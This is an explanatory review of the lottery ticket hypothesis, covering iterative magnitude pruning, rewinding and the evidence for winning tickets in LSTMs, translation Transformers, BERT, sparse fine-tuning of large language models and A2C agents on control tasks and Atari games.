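# Lottery tickets in reinforcement learning and language models, and what sparsity could do for sample efficiency

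## Winning tickets and how they are found

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little to reduce the network's errors. Engineers have known for decades that they can then prune the network, deleting most of its weights, often more than 90%, with little or no loss of accuracy. The pruned network needs less storage and computation to run, but pruning doesn't reduce the computation used in training, because the full network has to be trained first. Training only the small network from the start would avoid this, but such networks usually learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

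In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) argued that a small network can learn well if its connections start with the right values, and that a large network with random starting weights already contains such a small network. They called this subnetwork a winning ticket. A large network has so many possible subnetworks that it has a good chance of containing one with the right starting values. They also conjectured, without testing it, that ordinary training works by finding and training a winning ticket. Other researchers have since looked for winning tickets in language models and in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error.

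### The strict claim and the weaker test

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight, and a zero removes the weight. Sparsity is the share of weights that the mask removes, so a 90% sparse network keeps one weight in ten. (Frankle and Carbin quote the share that remains, so their "21%" network is 79% sparse.)

Suppose the full network starts from weights θ₀ and reaches its lowest error on held-back data at iteration j, with test accuracy a. If we apply a mask m to the same θ₀ and train the remaining weights on the same data with the mask fixed, the subnetwork reaches its lowest held-back error at iteration j′, with test accuracy a′. Under the lottery ticket hypothesis, some mask keeps only a small share of the weights and gives j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a. In the strict sense, a "winning ticket" is such a subnetwork, which is much smaller than the full network, at least as accurate and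 at least as quick to train.

Frankle and Carbin's clearest case was a network of 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. With 21% of the weights left, the winning ticket reached its lowest error on held-out data 38% sooner than the full network. Tickets continued to match the full network's accuracy until only about 3% of the weights remained. When they kept the mask but drew new random starting weights, accuracy began to fall at 21%. So at high sparsity, the ticket's structure alone could not explain its success.

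*Playing the Lottery with Rewards and Multiple Languages* (Yu, Edunov and colleagues, 2019) looked for tickets in language models and reinforcement learning agents. It tested whether a ticket beats a random ticket, meaning a subnetwork of the same size with a random mask and fresh random weights. Matching the full network was desirable but not required. The paper credits this looser standard to a revision of the hypothesis in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), but that revision still requires the subnetwork to reach the full network's accuracy.

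The same pruned network can pass one test and fail the other. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) measured where this happens in two image classifiers. In ResNet-20, when more than 80% of the weights remain, even randomly pruned networks match the full network's accuracy, so a ticket meets the accuracy condition without beating a random one. Between 80% and 13.4%, only carefully pruned networks match the full network. Below 13.4% none do, though a ticket may still do better than a randomly pruned network. In VGG-16, a much larger network, the boundaries are 16.8% and 1.2%. Much of the disagreement over whether tickets exist in some kind of model comes from mistaking a pass on the weak test for a pass on the strict one.

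A ticket can also look successful because the full network it is compared with was poorly trained. In *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment). After 78 passes through the data, the full network scored 88.0%, the ticket 87.1% and the same mask with new random weights 80.3%, so the ticket appeared to match the full network. After 160 passes the figures were 89.6%, 87.4% and 82.9%, and the ticket no longer matched. With a standard learning rate, the full network reaches 92.3%. The paper therefore reserves "jackpot" for a ticket that matches the full network at its best, and calls one that matches only a badly trained full network a "secondary prize". Ma and colleagues found no ticket that passed all their conditions, though some passed a slightly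 looser version.

In the strong form of the hypothesis, a large enough random network already contains a subnetwork that performs well with no weight training. Theorists have proved this for several kinds of network, and *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to attention, the core component of language models. Finding such subnetworks is harder than proving that they exist, but *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026) extracts one that classifies 88% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with 90.5% of the weights removed. Papers on the strong form, such as *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026), call any ticket that needs training "weak", a meaning unrelated to the weak test above.

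### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin's method for finding tickets works backwards from a trained network:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Rank the surviving weights by absolute size and remove the smallest, usually 20% of them.
4. Set every remaining weight back to its value in the saved copy.
5. Train this smaller network, and repeat from step 3 until it is small enough.

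The candidate ticket is the final mask together with the saved starting values. The weights are ranked by the rule of thumb that those ending up near zero matter least.

If each round removes a share p of the survivors, a share 1 − p remains after one round, (1 − p)² after two and (1 − p)^k after k. With p = 0.2:

| Rounds | Share of weights left | Left from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 800,000 |
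| 3 | 51.2% | 512,000 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 328,000 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 107,000 |
| 15 | 3.5% | 35,000 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 11,500 |

The steps shrink quickly. From a million weights, the first round removes 200,000 and the twentieth fewer than 3,000. To reach a chosen total sparsity P in n rounds, each round must remove 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n) of what is left, which for 90% in ten rounds is 20.6%. (Frankle and Carbin's paper gives p^(1/n) per cent for the rate per round. That does not produce the right total and looks like a slip.)

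It also matters whether weights are compared within each layer or across layers. In small networks, Frankle and Carbin pruned each layer separately, at its own fixed rate. In deeper networks, they ranked the weights of all the convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, together and removed the smallest. VGG-19's first convolutional layer has 1,728 weights and its last has 2.35 million, so pruning every layer at the same rate would have left the early layers with too few weights long before it removed most of the excess from the late ones.

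One-shot pruning takes less compute than iterative pruning, which trains the network many times. It trains the network once, prunes it in a single step, then resets and retrains the remaining weights. In the digit network, one-shot tickets were more accurate than the full network at sizes from 95% down to about 5% of the weights. Iterative tickets still learned faster and stayed accurate at smaller sizes, probably because a single training run gives a noisy ranking of the weights, and the iterative method ranks the remaining weights again after each round.

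### Rewinding

The original method failed on deeper networks at ordinary learning rates. Frankle and Carbin got it to work only by lowering the rate or by raising it gradually from zero at the start of training. The method also failed for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. With its weights reset to their starting values, the pruned network scored 73.7%, which was 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.1% of a network with a random mask.

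In rewinding, the experimenter trains the full network briefly, saves the weights, and after each pruning resets the surviving weights to those saved values instead of their initial ones. In the *Stabilizing* paper, Frankle and colleagues found that rewinding to a point between 0.1% and 7% of the way through training was enough to find winning tickets. With rewinding, an 80% sparse ResNet-50 lost no accuracy on ImageNet.

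In a follow-up that offered an explanation, they trained two copies of a pruned network on the same data in different random orders. They then mixed the two sets of trained weights in varying proportions and measured the error of each mixture. If the error always rose by less than two percentage points, they judged that both copies had settled in the same region of solutions and called the network stable. At high sparsity, pruned networks matched the full network only when they were stable. Pruned versions of ResNet-20 became stable 0.8% of the way into training, and those of ResNet-50 became stable 5.5% of the way. Before that point, the order of the training examples could still change which region a sparse network ended up in.

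Because rewound weights are no longer random, Frankle and colleagues switched from "winning ticket" to "matching subnetwork" for subnetworks that start from them. Yu and colleagues, like many others, use "winning ticket" whether the starting weights are random or rewound.

Rewinding is still the standard for accuracy. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, kept 1.44% of ResNet-20's weights and compared ways of choosing them. Rewinding reached 80.9% accuracy. Three well-known methods that pick the mask before training reached between 62.6% and 70.2%, and their own search, which starts from weights taken early in training, reached 80.3%. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, accept that tickets exist broadly but argue that they have not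 become a practical tool. They quote Frankle, who in 2023 no longer thought people should work on tickets as a research area.

### Three things that go by the name of ticket

In Frankle and Carbin's sense, a ticket is a sparse network that starts from random weights, or weights from very early in training, and does all its learning after the other weights have been pruned.

Work on language models gave "winning ticket" a second meaning. Developers first train a large model on a great deal of general text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower task. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (Chen, Frankle and colleagues, 2020) started from the pretrained weights of BERT, a language model from Google, and reset the weights that survived pruning to their pretrained values. The resulting network is also sparse, but its starting weights already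 hold what the full model learned from the general text, and that learning can inform the choice of mask.

The third sense is the easiest to misread because only the update is sparse. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, and that training those weights alone gives nearly the same model. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) trained a random 1%. In both cases all the other weights stay in place and take part in every calculation, so the model is as dense as before, as Mukherjee and colleagues explicitly note.

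| | Starting weights | Weights outside the mask | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse network trained from scratch (Frankle and Carbin) | Random, or from early in training | Removed | Sparse |
| Sparse subnetwork of a pretrained model (Chen and colleagues) | Pretrained | Removed | Sparse |
| Sparse update (Adewuyi and colleagues) | Pretrained | Frozen but still in use | Dense |

If a network can learn a task when only a random 1% of its weights are updated, that is not evidence that it could learn the same task with the other 99% removed.

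### Reinforcement learning and its shifting data

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent gathers its own data by choosing actions in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot, whereas an image classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures. At each environment step, the agent observes the situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number such as the points it has just scored. Its goal is to maximize its total reward over time, so it may need to give up some reward now to get more later.

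A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, it is usually a neural network. Many agents also train a value network, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given situation or action. Some agents have no separate policy network and take the action with the highest estimated value. Others train both a policy network, called the actor, and a value network, called the critic, whose estimates show which of the actor's choices turned out better than expected. Either network can be pruned.

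An on-policy agent trains only on steps its current policy took, then discards them. An off-policy agent can also learn from steps taken by an older version of itself or by another policy. It typically stores steps in a replay buffer, a large memory that it samples from repeatedly.

In the same scheme, a language model is the policy, the prompt is the observation, and the model's answer is the action. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for example to a mathematics problem, and the result is the reward. Adewuyi and colleagues use GRPO, a common on-policy method. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. Comparing answers with this average removes the need for a critic.

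An agent's training data change as it learns. A beginner at a platform game dies in the first room, so all its experience comes from that room, and it sees later rooms only once it has learned to reach them. The training targets change too, because a value network commonly learns to predict the reward just received plus its own slightly discounted estimate of future reward, and every update to the network changes that estimate.

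This makes it uncertain whether results from image classification carry over. Iterative magnitude pruning ranks weights by their size at the end of training, when the agent is seeing late-game data. The ticket then returns to early weights and must first learn the early game from experience it collects itself. The stability explanation of rewinding is also harder to apply. It concerns two copies of a network that see the same examples in different orders, but two agents whose behavior diverges early see different examples. Iterative magnitude pruning can still be run on an agent unchanged, because it needs no labels, only a trained network with large and small weights.

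Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2026), in *One Loop, Two Gains*, repeatedly retrained image classifiers as the labelled dataset grew. A mask found once and then frozen became mismatched to the data. When they restored some connections before each round and then pruned again, networks up to 95% sparse matched their dense counterparts. So changing data hurt a fixed mask but did not rule out winning tickets. This is a partial test for reinforcement learning, because the labelled dataset only grew, while an on-policy agent discards its old data.

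Sample efficiency is the performance an agent reaches for a given number of environment steps, and compute efficiency is the performance it reaches for a given number of arithmetic operations. Improving one can worsen the other. Raising an off-policy agent's replay ratio (the number of training updates per environment step) from one to eight may help it learn more from each step, but it takes roughly eight times the training arithmetic on the same experience. A 90% sparse agent might need about a tenth of the arithmetic per update, on hardware that can skip the zeros, but still need as many environment steps as a dense one.

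The strict hypothesis concerns training iterations, and how much new data an iteration uses depends on the setting. A classifier goes through the same images repeatedly, so training in fewer iterations does not necessarily mean seeing fewer distinct images. An on-policy agent collects new experience as it trains, so a ticket that learned in fewer iterations would also need fewer environment steps overall, unless finding it took more steps than it saved.

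## Tests for winning tickets in language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Training raises the probability of the words that actually follow. Yu and colleagues looked for winning tickets in two kinds of network that handle text, LSTMs and Transformers. An LSTM processes one word at a time and keeps a running memory of the earlier ones. A Transformer uses attention to relate all the words of a passage to each other. Today's large language models are Transformers.

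### The LSTM and the translation models

Yu and colleagues trained the LSTM, which had two layers of 650 units, on Wikitext-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and scored it by perplexity. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N words of a test text, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ). A perplexity of 100 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 100 words, so lower is better.

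They pruned in 20 rounds, each time removing 20% of the remaining weights, ranked across the whole network. After each round they rewound the surviving weights to their values at the end of the first pass through the data. Each ticket trained for ten passes, so the rewinding point was 10% of the way into training, slightly later than the 0.1% to 7% that Frankle and colleagues had found sufficient for image classifiers.

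Yu and colleagues found that winning tickets beat random tickets at every sparsity, and they could remove up to 90% of the weights without a noticeable rise in log perplexity. They then took away one part of the method at a time. Without rewinding, the tickets did slightly worse, mainly at intermediate sparsities. When one-shot pruning replaced iterative pruning, performance collapsed, and the ticket did worse than a random one once 80% of the weights were removed.

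The Transformers translated English into German. BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, takes the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a human translation, combines them by geometric mean, and lowers the result if the output is too short. The scale runs from 0 to 100, but even strong systems score well below 100 because a sentence has many good translations. The unpruned models in these experiments score in the high twenties, and differences of a few tenths are small. Brix, Bahar and Ney (2020), in *Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture*, gained 0.5 just by switching to another training algorithm.

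Yu and colleagues' smaller model, Transformer Base, scored 27.6 unpruned. They trained it for 50,000 updates and rewound to the weights after the first 1,000. Tickets again beat random tickets, and iterative pruning again mattered more than rewinding. The larger model, Transformer Big, has 210 million weights. At 67% sparsity, which takes five rounds of pruning, its ticket scored 28.9 against 29.2 for the full model, or 99% of the score with a third of the weights. (Elsewhere the paper gives the full model's score as 29.3.)

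Under the strict test, the Transformer Big result narrowly fails. The LSTM at 90% sparsity comes closer to passing, though Yu and colleagues set no threshold for a "noticeable" rise. The rest of the evidence is of the weak kind, as they said they intended. They also trained the translation models for a fixed number of updates, so the results don't show whether a ticket learns as quickly as the full network, which the strict hypothesis also requires.

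The size of the gap on the weak test depends on which weights are pruned. In a second experiment on Transformer Base, Yu and colleagues pruned only the attention and fully connected layers, leaving out the embeddings, the table that turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers. Random tickets now lost accuracy much faster, while the BLEU of winning tickets fell slowly and roughly linearly as sparsity rose. Yu and colleagues infer that a randomly initialized network can lose a large share of its embedding weights without harm but very few of the others. If so, random tickets did better when everything was pruned together because many of the weights they lost were expendable embedding weights.

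### The dispute over Transformers

A few months earlier, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, had looked for tickets on the same translation task and found none. Their masks came from gradual pruning, which gradually removes the smallest weights during a single training run and lets removed weights return. They saved the final mask, reset the surviving weights to their original random values and retrained the sparse network. At each sparsity, from 50% to 98%, they trained each of five masks five times. They also trained the same masks from fresh random weights, in some runs for twice as long. None of these networks matched the one that gradual pruning had produced, and the shortfall grew with sparsity. They thought the likely reason was the scale of the model and the complexity of the task.

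Yu and colleagues replied that Gale and colleagues had used one-shot pruning without rewinding, and that both choices hurt tickets. "One-shot" is a loose description, because the mask came from many small cuts within a single run. The two papers also made different comparisons. Gale and colleagues compared tickets with an equally sparse network from ordinary pruning, while Yu and colleagues compared them with random tickets. Both results can hold, because a ticket can beat a random ticket and still lose to ordinary pruning.

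Brix and colleagues ran the competing methods side by side on a Transformer with 60 million weights. Their tickets all came from iterative pruning. One set went back to the original random weights, as in Frankle and Carbin's first method, and the other rewound to weights from 5% of the way through training. These are their BLEU scores for English to German, averaged over two runs:

| Sparsity | Gradual pruning in one run | Tickets from the original weights | Tickets with rewinding |
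|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (full network) | 26.8 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| 40% | 26.5 | 25.8 | 27.1 |
| 60% | 25.9 | 24.9 | 26.4 |
| 80% | 24.8 | 23.2 | 24.8 |
| 90% | 22.9 | 20.9 | 21.7 |
| 95% | 20.2 | 18.1 | 17.4 |

Even with iterative pruning, tickets reset to their random starting weights did worse than gradual pruning at every sparsity, matching Gale and colleagues' result. With rewinding, tickets scored at least as well as the full network up to 40% sparsity, so they passed the strict test for accuracy up to that point. They scored within half a point of the full network at 60%, roughly matched gradual pruning up to 85%, and did worse than it beyond that. Results for English to French followed the same pattern.

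Yu and colleagues were therefore right that the missing rewinding mattered, and probably underestimated how much. Brix and colleagues ran no one-shot version, so their results can't show which of the two ingredients matters more, but they do show that tickets in a Transformer work when they start from partly trained weights. Even then, the gain over gradual pruning was about half a point at moderate sparsity, and gradual pruning needs only one training run. The best scores at high sparsity came from using tickets to remove the first 60% of the weights and gradual pruning for the rest, which gave 23.5 at 90% sparsity.

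They also gave every surviving weight in a layer the same magnitude, keeping only its sign. At 60% sparsity this network scored 26.8, equal to the full model. When they assigned the signs at random instead, a 50% sparse network dropped from 26.7 to 24.6. The signs thus seem to hold much of what a translation ticket needs from early training, although Brix and colleagues acknowledge that Frankle and others found signs insufficient in larger networks. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) cites work by Gadhikar and Burkholz, who showed that iterative pruning can miss a ticket because rewinding discards the signs learned in training, and the smaller network then struggles to relearn them.

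### Tickets in a pretrained model

BERT's developers pretrained it to fill in words hidden from text. Chen and colleagues ran iterative magnitude pruning on its 110 million weights, removing 10% of those remaining each round and resetting the rest to their pretrained values. They did this for the original fill-in task and for ten narrower ones, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). They counted a subnetwork as a ticket if it scored within one standard deviation of full BERT, which is close to the strict test for accuracy.

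By this standard every task had a winning ticket, and the highest sparsity that worked ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the task. Chen and colleagues then ran two controls at those sparsities. One kept the pretrained weights but used a random mask, and the other kept the ticket's mask but used random weights.

| Task | Sparsity | Full BERT | Ticket | Random mask, pretrained weights | Ticket's mask, random weights |
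|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 |
| CoLA | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| MNLI | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| QQP | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 90% | 54.9 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 53.5 |

On the first four tasks, both the mask and the weights clearly matter, but the 90% sparse ticket on WNLI provides no evidence. WNLI has only 640 training examples, and *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) reports that always giving the more common answer scores 56%. Full BERT has therefore learned nothing useful on this task, so any subnetwork can match it.

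Rewinding to a point partway through fine-tuning brought no notable gain, and on RTE, another small task, it lowered the score from 66.1 to about 62. Chen and colleagues saw the success of the pretrained weights as a return to the original hypothesis, in which tickets exist at the start of training. Researchers had previously found such tickets only in small image classifiers.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a ticket found for one task works on another, which would let one search serve many tasks. At 70% sparsity, only three of the eleven tasks' tickets did as well as the native ticket, the one found for the task being tested, on more than two other tasks. One of the three, the ticket for the fill-in task, matched the native ticket on every task. They call this subnetwork universal, but some of the native tickets it matched were too sparse to perform as well as full BERT. In a stricter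 comparison, they pruned the fill-in ticket to the highest sparsity at which each narrower task had a winning ticket. It then counted as a winning ticket on five of the ten tasks, came within half a point on three more, and fell 1.6 and 2.6 points short on the last two.

### Whether "winning" still means anything

Prasanna and colleagues pruned BERT in two ways, removing either individual small weights or whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the larger units that make up a Transformer layer. They kept pruning as long as the network retained 90% of full BERT's performance, a much looser standard than the strict test, and called the result the "good" subnetwork. For comparison, they made a random subnetwork of the same size and a "bad" one from the parts that pruning had removed. They reset all three to the pretrained weights and fine-tuned them again.

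Among subnetworks made of individual weights, the good ones did best, the random ones came next and the bad ones did worst, as expected. Among subnetworks made of whole heads and blocks, the random ones mostly did as well as the good ones. Even the bad ones averaged 0.67 across the tasks, about the same as older recurrent networks that use pretrained word representations (0.66 and 0.68), while bad subnetworks of individual weights averaged 0.51.

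The paper's title overstates this evidence. Most good subnetworks kept more than half of the model, so a bad one of equal size had to include parts of the good one. If the good subnetwork keeps 60% of the parts, for example, only 40% are left over, so a third of the bad one must come from the good one. Prasanna and colleagues also searched for the masks and scored them on the same data, which favors the good subnetworks. The near tie between good and random subnetworks of heads and blocks still needs an explanation. The choice of heads was unstable. When Prasanna and colleagues repeated the search with five different random starts for the small output layer that each task adds, the agreement about which heads survived was only 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so pruning could remove any of them with about equal success.

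In Frankle and Carbin's account, a ticket wins because random initialization happened to give it good starting values. Chen and colleagues instead reset the weights to values produced by a million training steps on the full network. They call these values an initialization, but the procedure could also be called rewinding with an extremely late rewinding point. Either way, the full network finishes its most compute-intensive training before any pruning starts. A BERT ticket is therefore evidence that a small part of a trained model can learn further tasks, but it doesn't show whether a small network could have learned the language from the beginning.

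The usual weak test also becomes too easy, because almost anything that keeps pretrained weights will beat a random ticket. Prasanna and colleagues' bad subnetworks averaged 0.67, while a random subnetwork of the same size with random weights averaged 0.52. A useful comparison gives both subnetworks the same pretrained weights and changes only the mask. In that comparison, "winning" is still meaningful for individual weights, where a random mask lowered BERT's score on MNLI by 15 points, but it means very little for whole heads and blocks.

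### Fine-tuning a sparse subset

Other researchers look for tickets by training only a subset of a pretrained model's weights, while the rest stay frozen but in use. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) chose the trainable weights at random from two matrices in each attention layer. They fine-tuned OPT models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion weights on eleven language tasks, with 1,000 training examples per task.

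Training a random 0.1% of the weights matched full fine-tuning at all three sizes. Training 0.001% of the largest model's weights, about 130,000, gave an average score of 75.2, compared with 75.8 for full fine-tuning. For the smallest model, the same fraction gave 57.0, compared with 62.4. The sparsest masks needed learning rates as high as 0.1, at which the other fine-tuning methods quickly diverge. Xu and Zhang argue that a sparse mask makes the error surface flatter, so large steps are safe, and puts the solution farther from the starting point, so large steps are also necessary. Earlier studies had typically treated random masks as a poor baseline.

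The small training sets helped sparse fine-tuning come close to full fine-tuning. When Xu and Zhang used all the training data for MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, the 1.3-billion-weight model scored 81.2 with full fine-tuning, 80.1 when they trained 0.1% of the weights, 74.5 with 0.01% and 72.2 with 0.001%. On an easier task, judging whether a film review is positive, the scores differed by less than one point. Xu and Zhang write that the capacity left after masking is insufficient for pretraining, so their term "winning tickets" does not cover sparse networks that learn from scratch.

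Random masks already do well, which limits how much careful selection can add, but several groups have found that it helps. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (Retault and Berreby, 2025) describes the main methods. LT-SFT fine-tunes the full model, resets it, and then trains only the weights that changed most. RoSA combines a sparse update with LoRA, the standard method of fine-tuning through small added matrices. RoSA's developers found that masks chosen after full fine-tuning worked best, but that random masks already beat LoRA on mathematical reasoning. In *Lottery Ticket Adaptation* (2024), Panda and colleagues looked for subnetworks specific to one task. Adewuyi and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that such subnetworks can reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new one.

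Retault and Berreby point out that LT-SFT involves no lottery, because its update starts at zero and so can't get a lucky start. They instead froze SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, and added a second full set of weights with random starting values, behind a gate that starts almost closed. They then ran iterative magnitude pruning on the second set. The task was to recognize handwritten digits, given to the model as grids of numbers. The model reached 99.05% accuracy before pruning, but accuracy fell with each round, and by the fourth it was almost as low as with a random mask. After five rounds only 3.46% of the added weights remained, so each round removed about half of the remaining weights or more, compared with the usual 20%. Retault and Berreby suspect that this pace or poor tuning caused the drop. They had no budget for repeated runs, so the result is only weak evidence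 against winning tickets in an update, though it doesn't support them either.

### Models with billions of weights

No one appears to have published a test of the full ticket procedure, starting from random weights, on a language model of the size now in use. The largest language network tested this way seems to be Yu and colleagues' Transformer Big, which has 210 million weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model that researchers often prune, is 38 times as large.

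These tests are hard to run because they take so much compute. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) is motivated by iterative pruning's need for several complete training runs. According to *Amber Pruner* (2025), even less demanding methods, which shape the sparse pattern during training, see limited use on large pretrained models because they increase training compute.

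Researchers mostly prune language models after training them. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) compares ways of doing so on the Llama 2 family, up to 70 billion weights, at sparsities from 50% to 75%. Some methods only delete weights, while others also adjust the remaining weights to compensate. *CAST* (2025) adds training, but it starts from pretrained weights and keeps exactly two of every four, a regular pattern that hardware can exploit. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) pursues sparsity while training a 1.5-billion-weight model, with speedups of up to 24%. It makes more of the activations, the values that pass between layers, zero for any given input, but no mask removes any weights.

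The nearest thing to a ticket test at scale comes from Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*. They trained a model with Llama-3.1-8B's architecture on 200 billion tokens (words or word fragments), pruned half of it and trained the remainder on 50 billion more. Their comparison models had the same pruned architecture but started from random weights. One set saw only the last 50 billion tokens, and the other saw all 250 billion. The figures are average accuracy on eight tests, in per cent:

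| Pruning method | What it removes | Pruned model | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | Any individual weights | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |
| SparseGPT | Any individual weights | 67.5 | 61.9 | 66.3 |
| SparseGPT 2:4 | Two of every four weights | 66.7 | 62.1 | 67.1 |
| FLAP | Groups of units | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Minitron-depth | Whole layers | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

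With equal training after pruning, the model that inherited trained weights always did better than the randomly initialized one. When the randomly initialized model got the full token budget, the result depended on the pruning method. Inherited models pruned by removing individual weights without a fixed pattern kept a lead of about one point. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra data can't fully replace what a sparse model inherits, while structured pruning, which removes larger parts, gives no lasting advantage. Their results don't fully fit that conclusion, since FLAP removes groups of units and kept its lead, while SparseGPT lost its lead when it had to follow the two-of-four pattern. The inherited advantage also shrank as they pruned more, and it roughly vanished when they cut the model from 32 layers to two.

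This result agrees with Gale and colleagues' finding that a sparse architecture with fresh random weights does worse than one that keeps its trained weights. The experiment does not test for winning tickets, because the pruned model continues from its final weights. A ticket test would reset those weights to their values at an early checkpoint of the 200-billion-token run and retrain the sparse model from there. None of Xu and colleagues' set-ups does this.

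## Tests for winning tickets in reinforcement learning agents

Game-playing agents usually have networks thousands of times smaller than today's language models, so researchers have enough compute to run the whole ticket procedure on them, starting from random weights. Yu and colleagues were the first to do so, in the same paper that tested the LSTM and the Transformers.

### The agents and the games

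Yu and colleagues used A2C (advantage actor-critic), which trains an actor and a critic together. Suppose the agent starts in situation s₀, plays n steps and collects rewards r₀ to rₙ₋₁. The advantage is

A = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀)

where V is the critic's estimate of future reward and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. If A is positive, play went better than the critic expected, and training makes the chosen action more likely. The critic meanwhile adjusts its estimates to bring A closer to zero.

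The first tests used three classic control tasks, in which the agent receives a few numbers describing a simple physical system. In CartPole, it pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a point per step, up to 200. In Acrobot, it swings a two-link arm above a line and loses a point per step. In LunarLander, it lands a spacecraft. The networks had three fully connected hidden layers, with 128 units each for CartPole and 256 each for the other two tasks.

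Frankle and Carbin had found tickets more easily in small fully connected networks than in deep convolutional ones, so Yu and colleagues also tested nine Atari games, which the agent plays from screen images. They used the same training settings and network design for all nine games, with four convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones.

The researchers used the same pruning procedure as for the LSTM, which leaves 1.2% of the weights after 20 rounds. They rewound the remaining weights to their values at the end of the first epoch, which was 5% of the way through training on classic control and 4% on Atari. They scored each ticket by its average reward over the last 100 games of training (the last 1,024 on Atari) and compared it with a random ticket of the same size. They repeated the whole process three times per game.

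### Results by game

Winning tickets beat random tickets on all three classic control tasks. The Atari results varied much more:

| Game | Winning ticket compared with random ticket | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | Clearly better | |
| Seaquest | Clearly better | |
| Berzerk | Clearly better | Tickets beat the full network; random tickets also improved in early rounds |
| Qbert | No explicit verdict | Tickets beat the full network |
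| Kangaroo | Clearly better | The full network had failed to learn |
| Breakout | Slightly better | Random tickets lost reward almost at once |
| Centipede | Slightly better | Random tickets improved in early rounds |
| Space Invaders | No explicit verdict | Random tickets lost reward almost at once |
| Krull | No better | Both did well even at the highest sparsity |

The Kangaroo results are unusual because, with the shared settings, winning tickets learned something while the full network and the random tickets learned nothing. The winning tickets still scored far below the several thousand points typical of a well-trained agent. This passes the weak test, but the strict test doesn't apply because matching a full network that can't play the game isn't meaningful. It is also unclear why the procedure worked here, because the first mask came from ranking the weights of an agent that had not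 learned the game. Perhaps a slightly smaller network happened to learn a little, which gave the next round a better agent to rank.

Yu and colleagues also removed rewinding and iterative pruning, one at a time, on the three control tasks and on Assault, Breakout and Seaquest. Both techniques helped, but how much varied widely between games.

### How much the curves can show

The main comparison is the weak test. Tickets and full networks trained for the same number of epochs, so the reward curves also allow a rough version of the strict test, which the tickets pass on Berzerk and Qbert. But Yu and colleagues did not define how close the rewards had to be to count as a match, or report the highest sparsity at which each game's ticket still matched the full network.

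Agents trained for the same number of epochs also didn't always get the same amount of experience. An epoch was 1,000 training batches on Atari, but a fixed number of games on classic control (160 for CartPole). A CartPole game lasts until the pole falls, so an agent that plays well gets more steps to learn from. This could widen a small early gap between a winning ticket and a random one.

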